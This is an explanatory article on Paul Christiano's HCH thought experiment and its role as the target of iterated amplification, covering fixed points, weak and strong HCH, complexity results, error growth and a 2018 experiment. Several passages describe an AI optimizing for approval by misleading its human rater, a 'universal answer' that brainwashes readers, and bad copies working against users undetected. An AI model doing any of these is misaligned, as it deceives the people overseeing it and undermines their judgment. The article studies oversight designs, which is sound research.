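# Humans Consulting HCH: Paul Christiano's 2016 definition and its use as the target of iterated amplification

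## What the 2016 post says and the problem it addressed

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI safety research. A person answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers anything the person asks by perfectly imitating that same person with access to the same machine. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined HCH in a very short post of 29 January 2016, which is now on the forum LessWrong as paulfchristiano (2018), *Humans Consulting HCH*. He offered it as a precise version of what a person would conclude after ample thought and help. It later became the ideal limit of iterated amplification, a method he proposed for training AI systems.

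The post addresses the problem of how to judge an AI that is smarter than its judge. Suppose a company trains an AI to give advice, and a person grades each piece of advice. As long as the person can tell good advice from bad, the AI learns to give good advice. Once the AI can produce plans that the person can't understand, the grades reflect only how good those plans look to that person.

Researchers call the aim here alignment, which Christiano described in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP as the property that an AI is trying to do what you want it to do. An AI that is aligned in this sense can still make mistakes, as a well-meaning employee can. One way to train an AI is imitation learning, in which the system studies records of what a person did and learns to produce what that person would do in a new case. A perfect imitator is only as good as the person. Another way is reinforcement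 learning, in which the system tries things out, receives a score for each attempt and shifts towards whatever scores well. It can learn to do better than the person could unaided, but if the person supplies the scores, it can also learn to exploit the person's mistakes.

### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano had been looking for a usable definition of good judgment since at least 2012. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for describing what is good by describing how to tell what is good. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make that idea exact. He proposed taking an emulation of a human (a faithful computer simulation), giving it powerful resources in a hypothetical environment, and adopting whatever values it eventually settled on. As far as he knew, this was the first precisely specified goal to clear a "not terrible" bar, but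 he did not think it was an adequate solution.

On 1 December 2014 he proposed something more modest in *Approval directed agents*, a post about a human called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. A goal-directed agent would instead choose the action that best achieves some outcome. Christiano thought that Arthur would fail more gently. If Hugh is lazy and rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes lazy too, and Hugh will probably notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal works against its user and has a motive to hide it.

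Hugh's ability limits Arthur's, because Arthur takes only those actions that look good to both of them. A chess-playing Arthur should make good moves, and those may differ from the moves Hugh thinks are good. Christiano replies that the rating is hypothetical. Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate an action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Because the real Hugh doesn't have to spend those hours, Arthur can hold billions of small decisions a second to the same standard, such as which line of play to explore next. The resulting system could be much smarter than Hugh.

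A few hours may still not be enough if Arthur knows things that Hugh could not work out in an afternoon. Three weeks later Christiano added the step that leads to HCH, which lets Hugh consult Arthur while rating Arthur's actions. The Arthur he consults also acts on Hugh's predicted ratings, and the Hugh behind those ratings can also consult an Arthur, and so on without end. In principle, this defines the whole chain before Arthur has done anything.

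In practice, the chain develops as Arthur learns from Hugh's ratings. Each time Arthur proposes an action, there is some chance that the real Hugh rates it. Arthur is a poor adviser at first, but as it improves, it helps Hugh judge actions better, and it then learns from those better ratings. Christiano called this bootstrapping and expected it to continue until the available technology, rather than the overseer, became the limit. This expectation is more a hope than an argument, because it assumes that Hugh, helped by a slightly weaker Arthur, can always judge a slightly stronger one.

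### A function for considered judgment

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, an earlier post than the one on HCH, Christiano dropped the agent and went after right answers in general. He imagines receiving a question Q as a computer file, with a few days to answer it. He may write programs, run experiments or talk to a friend. He may also put any question he likes to an oracle, a black-box function J that replies at once. Write Rᴶ(Q) for the answer he ends up with. Then J represents his considered judgment if

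Rᴶ(Q) = J(Q) for every question Q,

which means that days of work with J's help never lead him to an answer different from J's own. Such a J is a fixed point, and there may be more than one.

The post also gives a recipe for approximating J, which shows how a real person can train a system whose definition refers to itself. Christiano assumes a very good prediction program and a log of past questions and answers. To compute J(Q), the program adds Q to the log and predicts the next entry. In 1% of cases, Christiano also works on a training question for the full few days with J as his helper, then adds the question and his answer to the log. If the program predicts perfectly, J(Q) is exactly what he would have answered with J's help, as the definition requires.

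His first version of the recipe drew the training questions at random. This fails because nearly all random strings are meaningless, and a program that predicts 99.999% of the answers correctly might still get every meaningful question wrong. He fixed this by also training the program to predict which questions come up during the work, and drawing the training questions from those predictions.

### The definition

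By January 2016, Christiano had most of the parts, and the post on HCH presents them in a simple form. Hugh has a question-answering machine. When he asks it Q, the machine perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer Q if Hugh had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on. The last letter of "HCH" stands for "HCH", and Christiano credits this recursive acronym to "Eliezer" (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk). He claims that the process is, for now, the best way to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment". He adds that HCH has plenty of problems, but he doesn't know of anything better.

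One advantage of HCH over the earlier attempts is that no single Hugh has to think for very long. In *Approval directed agents* Christiano had worried that a person who reflects for a very long time might end up with different priorities or become convinced that he is living in a simulation, and he called the reflection in his own 2012 proposal "truly outlandish". In HCH the extra thought can come from extra copies of Hugh, each doing something close to a normal day's work.

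The post does not specify how long Hugh has to think, so its definition of HCH is exact only once someone chooses a time. Giving Hugh ten seconds would produce a very different process from giving him a week. Rafael Harth, commenting on the LessWrong copy, described HCH as a family of schemes with two parameters, the human and the time each human has to think.

The text exists in two wordings, one published on LessWrong on 25 November 2018 and the other on the website Arbital. The Arbital version, *Humans consulting HCH*, is part of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, a collection of about forty posts supported by a grant from the Future of Life Institute. It doesn't mention Hugh. It starts with a woman whose machine imitates her, then "to make things twice as tricky" gives the imitated woman a machine of her own, and trails off in an ellipsis. The LessWrong version makes the definition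 recursive in one sentence, because the machine that Hugh would have is the same machine being defined. It also links to strong HCH, a later version with richer communication between the copies, so Christiano must have edited the text after January 2016. The Arbital copy is undated but is probably closer to what he first wrote.

### Three versions that someone could build

No machine imitates anyone perfectly, and Christiano calls HCH an "inaccessible ideal". He therefore defines three variants, each of which puts an existing kind of system in the place of the perfect imitation:

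- **HCHᴾ**, for a prediction algorithm P, is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- **max-HCHᴬ**, for a reinforcement learning algorithm A, is the output A gives when it maximizes the rating of a human who has consulted max-HCHᴬ.
- **HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ**, for a given set of traders and trading rules, is the market's prediction of what a human will say after consulting HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ.

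The recipe with the log of questions and answers is an HCHᴾ in all but name.

Christiano warns that HCHᴾ is "totally different" from P's prediction of HCH, though the two sound alike. For example, Hugh might want to know whether 8,633 is prime. He only needs to try the 24 primes below 93 as divisors, and he gives each division to the machine. In HCH, a perfect copy of Hugh does each division carefully. The copy working on 89 finds that 89 × 97 = 8,633, and Hugh answers "not prime".

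Now suppose the machine is HCHᴾ, where P is a mediocre predictor. Asked whether 89 divides 8,633, P wrongly predicts that Hugh would say no. Hugh gets 24 "no" answers and answers "prime". HCHᴾ predicts what Hugh would say with this unreliable helper, so "prime" is the *correct* prediction. If P were predicting HCH, "prime" would be an error, and P would do better to say "not prime" if it had any way of working that out. This is why HCHᴾ will generally make worse predictions, as Christiano says, and also why it is easier to implement. We can train P by letting the real Hugh use HCHᴾ and recording what he says, but we have no way to record what HCH would say.

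On Arbital he makes a parallel point about reinforcement learning, comparing max-HCHᴬ with an algorithm that maximizes the score HCH itself would assign. He identifies the second design with the one in his post *Abstract approval-direction*, where an agent picks the action *a* that maximizes V(*a*), the extent to which its human operator would consider *a* a good action "upon reflection". HCH would supply the reflection. He thought this design much more likely than max-HCHᴬ to yield good actions. He doesn't explain why, but one clear difference is that every adviser inside HCH is a faithful Hugh, while the advice that reaches the human in max-HCHᴬ comes from an algorithm optimizing for a high rating.

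Ordinary reinforcement learning needs someone to score its outputs. HCH can't be run, so it can't provide those scores, and the algorithm has no feedback to learn from. With max-HCHᴬ, a real person scores the outputs with help from the current system.

That number comes from a much more limited kind of reflection. If human judgments are to serve as training data, people must actually carry out the reflection that produces them, and *Abstract approval-direction* suggests week-long sessions between people and existing AI systems as a practical option. Christiano thought this might be enough because of cases like the following. Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. To reward it sensibly, the judge only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given what the AI knows and how long it has to think. Christiano considered it a key open question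 whether people with AI assistants can really come to understand everything their systems "understand".

### Two hopes and the tension between them

In Christiano's best case, each variant would be as capable as the predictor, learner or market inside it and would be aligned with the person's enlightened judgment, at least when the person is "suitably prudent and wise".

The definitions set an upper limit on capability, since HCHᴾ can't be more capable than P. Christiano didn't know whether the variants reach that limit, but his intuition was that max-HCHᴬ probably can and that HCHᴾ and HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ probably can't. On Arbital, the predictor and the market are described only as "much dicier". The post gives no reason, but a likely one is that people can recognize a good answer they could never have written. A learner that searches for high ratings can use its full ability to find such answers.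 But a predictor that is superb at chess would still, as HCHᴾ, output only the move that Hugh and his helpers would have come up with.

Christiano again proposes HCH as the standard for alignment. A variant is aligned if HCH would judge that it reflects the person's enlightened judgment. A system could therefore fulfil this hope completely and still give bad answers if HCH's own judgment is bad, and the post does not argue that HCH's judgment is good.

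Christiano saw that the hopes also conflict, because a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to serve the human's interests. Suppose max-HCHᴬ presents Hugh with a long argument for a new drug. If A is good at finding text that earns high ratings, some of that text will earn them by misleading him. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano grants that merely seeing an output optimized for approval might distort a person's judgment, and he reports that some researchers consider this a deal-breaker. Hugh can defend himself by refusing to read long technical arguments, or by first asking the system whether looking at the answer would lead him into a mistake, a precaution from *Implementing our considered judgment*. But he will also turn away some sound arguments for drugs that work. A more trusting Hugh would get those drugs but would be easier to fool. The 2016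 post ends by asking, without answering, whether a prudent human can achieve both goals.

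## How the recursion works and what it could compute

Christiano uses HCH as a standard for judging other systems, so it matters whether the definition settles what HCH would answer. Let M be the machine, treated as a function from questions to answers, and let H(Q, M) be the answer Hugh gives to Q when he can consult M. The machine imitates Hugh perfectly if

M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q.

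This equation has the same form as Christiano's earlier equation for considered judgment, and an M that satisfies it is again a fixed point. It provides a way to check a proposed M but not a method for finding one. Depending on how Hugh answers questions, the equation may have one solution, many, or none.

### One case that ends and two that fail

Ought, a research organization that studied ways to divide hard thinking among many people, gives a small working example in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Suppose someone asks Hugh for 351 × 5,019. He asks the machine for 300 × 5,019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks for 50 × 5,019 and gets 250,950. He asks the machine to add these two numbers and the remaining 5,019, and answers 1,761,669.

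Each of his questions goes to another Hugh, who can split it again. The Hugh with 300 × 5,019 might ask for 3 × 5,019 and put two zeros on the end. The Hugh with 3 × 5,019 works it out himself. He never consults the machine, so his answer is 15,057 whatever M is, and any M that passes the test must give the same answer. This determines the answer to 300 × 5,019, which helps determine the answer to 351 × 5,019. The same argument works for any questions whose chains of sub-questions always end. These questions are called well-founded, and the equation has exactly one solution for them.

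If Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged and returns its answer, then H(Q, M) is M(Q), and the equation becomes M(Q) = M(Q). Every machine satisfies this, including one that answers "7" to everything.

A contrary Hugh causes the opposite problem. When he gets a certain yes-or-no question, he asks the machine M the same question and returns the opposite of its reply. M therefore can't imitate him by giving a fixed answer, but it can by tossing a fair coin. If M says yes with probability *p*, Hugh says yes with probability 1 − *p*, and the two probabilities are equal when *p* is one half.

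Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano use this trick in a more general setting in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). Their oracle answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. In one example, a program asks the oracle what the program will output and then outputs the opposite, which causes no contradiction if the oracle answers at random. They prove that a consistent oracle always exists. Random answers can therefore give Hugh a solution where there would otherwise be none, but they don't help when there is more than one solution.

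We can look for a solution by trial, though this doesn't always find one. If messages are limited to 10 kilobytes, a machine is a finite (though unimaginably large) table with one answer for each message. We start with any table, have Hugh answer every message with its help, and use his answers as the next table. If Hugh always responds to the same situation in the same way, the sequence must eventually repeat a table, because there are only finitely many, and then it cycles. A fixed point is a table that reproduces itself, which is a cycle of length one. The contrary Hugh never reaches one, because his answer flips between yes and no forever. With well-founded questions, the process works from any starting table. Questions that depend on no others are settled after one round, questions that depend only on those are settled after two, and so on.

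### What readers asked in 2018

In a comment on paulfchristiano's LessWrong post, Richard Kennaway asked where the recursion stops. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the simulated Hugh does too, and it is hard to see how a Hugh further down could act differently.

Another reader, Vaniver, replied that the Hughs behave differently because they get different questions. Suppose Hugh wants to prove a mathematical conjecture and can't, but sees that he could if he had lemmas A, B and C. He asks for each one separately. The Hugh who gets A may need three smaller lemmas, and the Hugh who gets the first of those may see a proof at once. Each Hugh returns his proof to the Hugh who asked for it. Hugh can also send down a record of how the question has been divided so far, so that a later Hugh can notice if he is going in a circle. A Hugh who is stuck can report that he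 made no progress. One drawback is that thousands of Hughs in different branches may prove the same lemma.

Kennaway accepted that this works if Hugh only asks questions that are "smaller" than his own in some well-ordered sense. But he doubted that it gains anything, since Hugh would have reached the same result by himself, only more slowly. That is true for multiplication, but HCH is useful because Hugh has a deadline. Ought gives each worker 15 minutes and treats replies as instant, since otherwise all the work in the tree would have to fit into the top worker's 15 minutes. A worker who could never finish a proof in that time can still use one that took a thousand others 15 minutes each.

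A commenter called cousin_it raised a more worrying possibility, a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving the same answer. If Hugh always consults the machine before he answers, a machine that gives the universal answer to every question imitates him perfectly. Christiano conceded that if the questions aren't well-founded, HCH isn't uniquely defined even once we have specified H. He added that ruling out a bad solution takes work, and that he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer".

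Well-founded questions rule out that solution. The Hugh who gets 3 × 5,019 reads nothing from the machine, so it can't brainwash him, and a machine that gave the universal answer to his question would fail the test. But this guarantee fails if a strange reply can provoke Hugh into asking his original question again, so he has to keep to smaller questions whatever replies he gets. Even then, a Hugh near the bottom could think up a persuasive falsehood himself and send it upwards.

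A budget enforces the rule without relying on Hugh to follow it. In Ought's version, each question comes with a number of calls that Hugh may use. He gives part of his budget to every question he asks and gets back whatever is unused. Each budget is smaller than the one above it, so every chain of questions ends. Ought describes HCH as the limiting case in which the budget is unbounded. In the multiplication example, the answer stops changing once the budget is large enough. With the contrary Hugh, the top answer has no limit because each extra level reverses it.

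### Weak and strong HCH

In the version discussed so far, called weak HCH, each copy receives one question as plain text, returns one answer and then no longer exists. This makes it hard to work on anything that is too long to read. For example, Hugh can't sort a list of a million numbers in 15 minutes, and he can't give each half to a different copy because he doesn't have time to get through the list.

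Pointers solve this by letting Hugh pass on a large piece of text as a short label, without reading it. If he asks "What is [300] * [5019]?", where the brackets mark what to hide, the next Hugh sees "What is #1 * #2?" and can either look at the number behind a label or pass the label on to another Hugh.

With pointers, Hugh can sort the list without reading it. He receives the request "Sort #1" and asks for the items of #1 to be dealt into two piles, which come back as #2 and #3. He asks one copy to sort #2 and another to sort #3, gets the sorted lists back as #4 and #5, and asks a third copy to merge them. That copy looks only at the first number in each list, puts the smaller one at the front, and asks for the rest to be merged. About twenty rounds of halving reduce a million numbers to single items, and no copy looks at more than a few numbers.

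Strong HCH has pointers and also lets Hugh send follow-up messages, both of which Christiano introduced in a post called *Strong HCH*. In Ought's example, Hugh asks a copy for the size of an American football field and gets back an answer and a pointer to the copy in its state after answering. He can then send that copy the message "What about a soccer field?", which would make no sense to a new copy. The copy's earlier state also remains available, so Hugh can start a second conversation from the same point. He can also include pointers to copies in his messages, for instance to have two copies debate a question.

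With this richer communication, Hugh could keep writing to the same copy and end up with one adviser who has been thinking for years, which Christiano wanted to avoid. Somebody would have to tell Hugh not to do this, or limit how many messages a copy can receive.

According to Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, most people took "HCH" to mean the weak version, while Christiano had come to mean the strong one. A claim about what "HCH" can do may therefore hold for only one version.

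Ought places both forms in a longer series of ways to get more out of a worker with 15 minutes. After a single attempt, the simplest is a chain of shifts, in which each worker improves the previous one's partial answer and leaves notes for the next. Recursion comes next, then pointers and follow-up messages. The later entries mostly deal with mistakes. In plain recursion, one bad answer near the top can ruin the result, and a copy's work can't be changed once it has replied. Ought therefore suggests keeping every workspace open to improvement and passing each correction on to whatever depends on it. It also suggests giving workers a pointer to the whole tree of questions, because the overall result could be wrong even if each worker does something sensible in their own workspace.

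Meta-execution, which Christiano devised, is the most elaborate idea in the series. A group of Hughs makes each decision that a single Hugh would normally make after reading a question. They start from the question "What action should we take in context #1?" and open #1 only piece by piece. If reading an entire message would make Hugh malfunction, the group may be able to analyze it without any one Hugh reading all of it. Meta-execution is therefore a possible defence against the universal answer, but only if the harm comes from reading the whole message.

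### From PSPACE to every computable problem

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger worked out how much these differences matter in principle. A complexity class is a set of problems that a computer can solve within some limit on time or memory that grows with the input's length, *n*. Polynomial limits grow like *n*² or *n*³, and exponential ones like 2ⁿ. The table shows each class with the most limited arrangement that Hubinger lists as reaching it. Debate is a proposal in which two AIs argue before a human judge.

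| Class | Problems in it | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | An AI that imitates a human working alone |
| PSPACE | Solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Weak HCH |
| R | Solvable by some program that always finishes | Strong HCH |

Each class contains the ones above it. Determining who wins from a given position in chess, generalized to boards of any size, is a problem in EXP that no polynomial-time program can solve.

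Hubinger assumes that Hugh can reliably carry out any polynomial-time procedure, but nothing harder on his own. Consulting M counts as a single step, however much work the answer would take. Hubinger also assumes perfect training, so that M satisfies the equation exactly. An arrangement reaches a class if, for every problem in the class, Hugh can follow some strategy that makes M's answers correct.

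In all of Hubinger's strategies, Hugh simulates a Turing machine, a very simple model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, a current state, and rules that determine what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. A Turing machine can compute anything an ordinary computer can.

His first result was that weak HCH can solve any problem in PSPACE. Hugh receives a complete snapshot of the computer, including its tape. He carries out one step from the rulebook, sends the new snapshot to the machine and passes back the answer. Unlike the Hugh who relays every question, he moves the computation one step closer to the end each time, and the last Hugh sees the computer stop and reports the result. The strategy works as long as the tape fits into a message that Hugh can read. A computer that runs for an exponential time can fill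 an exponentially long tape, which is too long for such a message.

To reach EXP, Hugh never writes the tape down. A commenter sketched a proof along these lines under Hubinger's post. Hubinger already had a similar one, which he published on 22 July 2020. In his version Hugh numbers the cells from wherever the head is, so that cell 0 is under the head, cell −1 is to its left and cell 1 is to its right. He then has to answer only two kinds of question:

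- *What are the state and cell 0 at step i?* Hugh asks for the state and cell 0 at step *i* − 1, and for the cells on either side of the head at that step. The rulebook gives him the new state and tells him what the computer wrote and how the head moved, so he knows what is under the head now.
- *What is in cell j at step i?* Hugh asks for the state and cell 0 at step *i* − 1, which tell him how the head moved. If it moved right, the present cell *j* was cell *j* + 1 a step earlier, so he asks what that cell held. If the cell was under the head, he gives the symbol that the computer has just written over it.

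Every question about step *i* leads only to questions about step *i* − 1, and Hugh can answer questions about step 0 from the original problem. The questions are therefore well-founded, so M must answer them correctly. They are also short, because even a step number as large as 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits. To solve the original problem, Hugh works out a step by which the computer must have finished and asks for its state at that step.

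Most questions lead to two or three more, so the number of Hughs grows exponentially with the number of steps, which is itself exponential in *n*. Vast numbers of them answer the same question about the same cell, as with Vaniver's duplicated lemmas but on a much larger scale.

Hubinger's proofs show only that an arrangement reaches at least a certain class. For weak HCH, EXP is also the upper limit if the questions are well-founded and messages never exceed some fixed polynomial length. There are then only exponentially many possible messages, and an ordinary computer could work out Hugh's answer to each in exponential time.

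Pointers let strong HCH avoid this limit. Hugh returns to the first strategy, but the tape is now a chain of cells that each point to their neighbours. He opens the cell under the head, changes it and follows a pointer left or right, which takes the same effort whether the tape has ten cells or a trillion. Ought also notes that recursion with pointers can run any computation. This requires unlimited storage behind the pointers, which no physical computer can provide, and a program that eventually stops. If the program never stops, the chain of Hughs never ends either, and "yes" and "no" both satisfy the equation.

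### What the theorems are worth

One commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* objected that people are nothing like polynomial-time algorithms. He could solve small instances of a problem thought to lie outside P, but he couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, which is a problem in P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows as inputs get longer, whereas a person runs out of time or patience. He also found the proofs less convincing than the original one for debate. In that proof the debaters narrow in on the point where they disagree, which is also how debate should work in practice, but nobody expects HCH to answer real questions by simulating Turing machines, as it does in the proofs.

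Hubinger called the proofs something like analogies that give a sense of how powerful each proposal is in theory, which seems fair. In all of them, Hugh follows instructions that already contain the method for solving the problem. The proofs therefore show that HCH can run any program in these classes despite short messages and short working days, but not that Hugh would find the right program. Nobody has a program to give him for a question such as which drug to develop next.

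Some famous results of this kind no longer hold when the problem involves human judgment. We can ask a person for their judgment but can't write it out as a formula, so a proof must treat it as a black box. For example, a single untrusted but powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of the right answer to any PSPACE problem, but the proof of this result rewrites the problem in terms of polynomials, which is impossible if part of it is a black box. The result for debate still holds with a black box, and the strategies for HCH still work if the questions to the black box are short enough for Hugh to handle. When the simulated computer consults the black box, Hugh can consult it too.

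Complexity classes also don't measure how much work people must do. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier work on debate established what it can solve in principle but didn't analyze how much human oversight it would need in practice. They measure this oversight by the smallest number of bits of a debate that the judge must inspect to decide it correctly. In HCH, by contrast, each Hugh reads very little, but there may be more Hughs than atoms in the universe.

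The objection most relevant to HCH as a training target concerns the assumption that M satisfies the equation exactly. Another of Hubinger's commenters argued that we can't build machines that solve problems outside P. This has to mean that we can't build machines that solve them with practical resources as the problems grow, since any laptop can solve small instances of very hard problems. If a perfectly trained M would solve such problems, then no real machine can be one, and safety arguments that assume a perfectly trained M don't apply to the systems we could build. Hubinger agreed that arguments about the perfect case don't necessarily carry over to real models. He didn't think this was necessarily bad news for the proposals, but it means that they need guarantees that hold even when training falls short of the fixed point.

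## HCH as the limit of iterated amplification

Since nobody can run HCH and record its answers, iterated amplification works towards them in rounds, and each round needs only a person and the AI from the round before. Amplification lets Hugh answer questions with the help of several copies of the current AI, which makes a more capable but slower system. Distillation then trains a new AI to reproduce that system's answers quickly and without Hugh. If A(n) is the AI after n rounds, then

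A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A(n))).

In each round, Hugh receives a question, splits it into smaller questions, sends these to copies of A(n), reads their replies and writes his own answer. After he has answered many questions this way, the trainers fit a model to the questions and his final answers, so that it learns to answer questions directly. This model is A(n+1), and Hugh consults copies of it in the next round.

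Suppose distillation is perfect, so A(n+1) gives the answer Hugh would give with A(n)'s help. Suppose also that A(0) perfectly imitates Hugh working alone, which is how the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) starts the loop. Then A(1) answers as Hugh would if he could consult copies of himself who can't consult anyone. A(2) answers as he would if those copies had helpers too. In general, A(n) behaves like a tree of Hughs with n levels of helpers below the top one. In the earlier multiplication example, A(0) can work out 3 × 5,019, A(1) can use that to get 300 × 5,019, and A(2) can use that to get 351 × 5,019.

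If each Hugh asks ten questions, the tree corresponding to A(3) contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 Hughs, and the tree corresponding to A(10) contains about eleven billion. But the real Hugh makes only ten calls to a fast AI per question, because A(n) has already learned to do the work of all the levels below. Without distillation, each extra level would multiply the work needed for an answer by about ten.

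The loop is the previous section's trial-and-error search for a fixed point, with a trained model in place of the enormous table. So if the questions are well-founded, A(n) agrees with HCH wherever the chains of sub-questions are at most n steps long. In this sense, HCH is the limit of A(n) as n grows.

If the questions aren't well-founded, the result can depend on A(0), as it does for the Hugh who relays every question unchanged. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and others expect a milder form of this in practice, because people won't always manage to split a question into strictly smaller ones and training only reaches a finite depth. Several fixed points may then be possible, and the early models' predictions would determine which one the process reaches.

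According to Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, perfect distillation would also require infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. If a real learning algorithm P converges, it converges to its own prediction of what Hugh would say with its help, which is HCHᴾ rather than HCH.

### The target and the procedure

HCH defines certain answers, and iterated amplification is one way to try to train a model to give them. Zhu calls the relationship between the two "very commonly misunderstood" in *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*. None of the trained AIs produces its answers the way a tree of Hughs would. During amplification, copies of the current AI divide up a task, which is the closest the process comes to a tree, but this tree has only one level.

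Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, treat this as an advantage. They use the tree only to generate training data and then discard it, so the model can find a faster method that deals with the problem as a whole. The drawback is that HCH specifies what the model should answer but not how it should reach the answer. A model could match HCH on every training question by a method Hugh would not approve of, and then answer a new kind of question very differently from HCH.

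Christiano first proposed the loop in 2016 under the name ALBA. In his code for ALBA, applying HCH was one step inside the amplification function, so he then used the name HCH for both the ideal and part of the procedure. The name "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" comes from a 2018 summary by Ajeya Cotra, which Zhu recommends as an introduction. In May 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, published a critical summary on its blog (MIRI 2018) that treats the ALBA post and Cotra's as descriptions of the same approach. Christiano and his co-authors then shortened the name to "Iterated Amplification" for their experiment.

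### Limits other than HCH

Amplifying and distilling doesn't always lead to HCH. If Hugh can put only one question to one copy, A(n) behaves like a chain of n + 1 Hughs, so A(10) stands for eleven people instead of eleven billion. If amplification means showing the AI more and more facts instead of letting it consult copies, the result is neither a tree nor a chain of Hughs.

Programs that teach themselves Go also alternate the two operations. They start with random moves, use search or self-play to find better ones, and train a network to pick those moves directly. The limit of this process, if a program could reach it, would be perfect play, which would contain no human judgment because the rules of Go determine who has won. Christiano and colleagues see this as the main difference from their own method, which has no outside measure of success. What counts as a good answer in their method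 depends entirely on how Hugh splits questions and combines the replies.

The limit also depends on the method of distillation. It is HCH if each new AI imitates the amplified system. But Christiano and his co-authors suspected that many important applications would instead train the AI to give answers that the amplified system scores highly. This leads towards max-HCHᴬ, the variant from the 2016 post in which a learner maximizes the rating of a human who has consulted it. The two targets may be more similar than they look, since a Hugh inside HCH could also search all possible texts for the one he would rate highest. HCH avoids the dangers of optimizing for approval only if Hugh doesn't do this.

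### How errors grow

Small errors in distillation can add up quickly. As an illustration, suppose that every answer relies on ten sub-answers, that one wrong sub-answer spoils the whole answer, and that each distillation adds an error on 0.1% of questions. Hugh himself never makes a mistake. If eₙ is an upper bound on the error rate of A(n), then

eₙ₊₁ = 10eₙ + 0.1%.

A(0) is wrong at most 0.1% of the time, A(1) at most 1.1% and A(2) at most 11.1%. For A(3) the bound is 111.1%, which is too high to be useful. An answer from A(3) is right only if all 1,111 steps in its tree are right. If the errors are independent, that happens about a third of the time.

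These numbers are invented, and errors may do less damage in real tasks, since Hugh can often see that one of ten replies doesn't fit with the others. In October 2016, Christiano proposed a remedy called reliability amplification, in which three copies of the AI make each decision instead of one. They discuss it, each proposes an action, and each votes for all the proposals it approves of. We then choose at random among the proposals with the most votes.

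Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of being bad, which for Christiano meant working against the user, not just being mistaken. The chance that at least two of the three are bad is about 0.03%. Exactly one is bad much more often, and the outcome then depends on whether the two good copies can recognize each other's proposals as good. If they always can, voting cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.03%. Applied to every sub-answer in the illustration above, a vote this effective would keep the error near 0.1% at every level.

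Voting doesn't help when copies of the same model fail on the same question. If all three copies misread it, for example, voting makes the wrong answer more certain. Christiano proposed handling such questions separately through security amplification, which would make it harder for any input to make the whole group fail.

Good copies may also fail to agree. In one of Christiano's examples, there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. If the copies can't tell that the other good answers are good, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. A bad copy that is much smarter than the others could also influence the outcome in ways they don't notice. Finally, copies that spend time arguing have less time to think, so reliability amplification makes the system less capable. Christiano hoped that alternating it with ordinary amplification would make the system both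 more reliable and more capable, but he wasn't certain it would. *Prize for probable problems* lists obstacles that might completely defeat his approach, including errors that are "amplified by amplification" and hard to control.

A system can also go wrong when every part of it is trying to help. In an example from *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a user wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents decides that more views would help, and another group, which doesn't know why anyone wants more views, counts each view three times. Zhu accepts that a goal passed down through a hundred helpers would normally become badly distorted. Christiano's answer is to aim for what he calls corrigibility, which in the FAQ means that an AI is extremely cautious about whether it is helping and checks with its overseer when unsure. He hoped that AIs that were cautious enough in this way would want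 to become more so, strengthening the property with each round.

Zhu also says the plan does not rely on imitation alone. Each new AI should be stronger than the last but much weaker than the amplified system that trains it. This gives the amplified system a chance to catch misbehavior through thorough audits at random moments, and to penalize it severely. But according to Zhu, how to keep a system aligned while making it more capable was still an open question in 2018.

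### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI, tested whether a model could learn in this way without ever seeing a correct answer to the questions that it had to learn. The model, X, was a small Transformer, the kind of neural network on which language models are based, and it began by answering at random. It had to learn five tasks:

- following a shuffle of 64 items through up to 63 repetitions;
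- finding a variable's value from a list of definitions;
- adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern;
- finding the distance between two points in a network;
- finding which tree in a group of trees contains a given point.

In the shuffling task, for example, the expert might need to find where an item ends up after 13 shuffles. The expert asks X where the item is after six shuffles, asks where an item in the resulting position would be after another six, and then looks up the last shuffle directly. X learns to answer questions about six shuffles from questions about three, and five halvings reduce 63 shuffles to one.

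The expert could not answer millions of questions, so the researchers also trained a second model, H′, to predict which sub-questions the expert would ask and how the expert would combine the replies. Four processes ran at the same time rather than in separate rounds. The first recorded the expert working with X's help, and the second trained H′ on those records. The third used H′ and copies of X to answer a large number of questions, and the fourth trained X on those answers, which improved as X did.

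X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than an identical model trained on the correct answers. Each question took about twice as much computation. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the expert, depending on the task. Amplification needed so few calls partly because the expert's job was so simple, and the researchers expected realistic tasks to need far more. Errors carried over from easier questions to harder ones, as in the illustration above. In the shuffling task, the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was one level below, but the losses were small enough for training to succeed.

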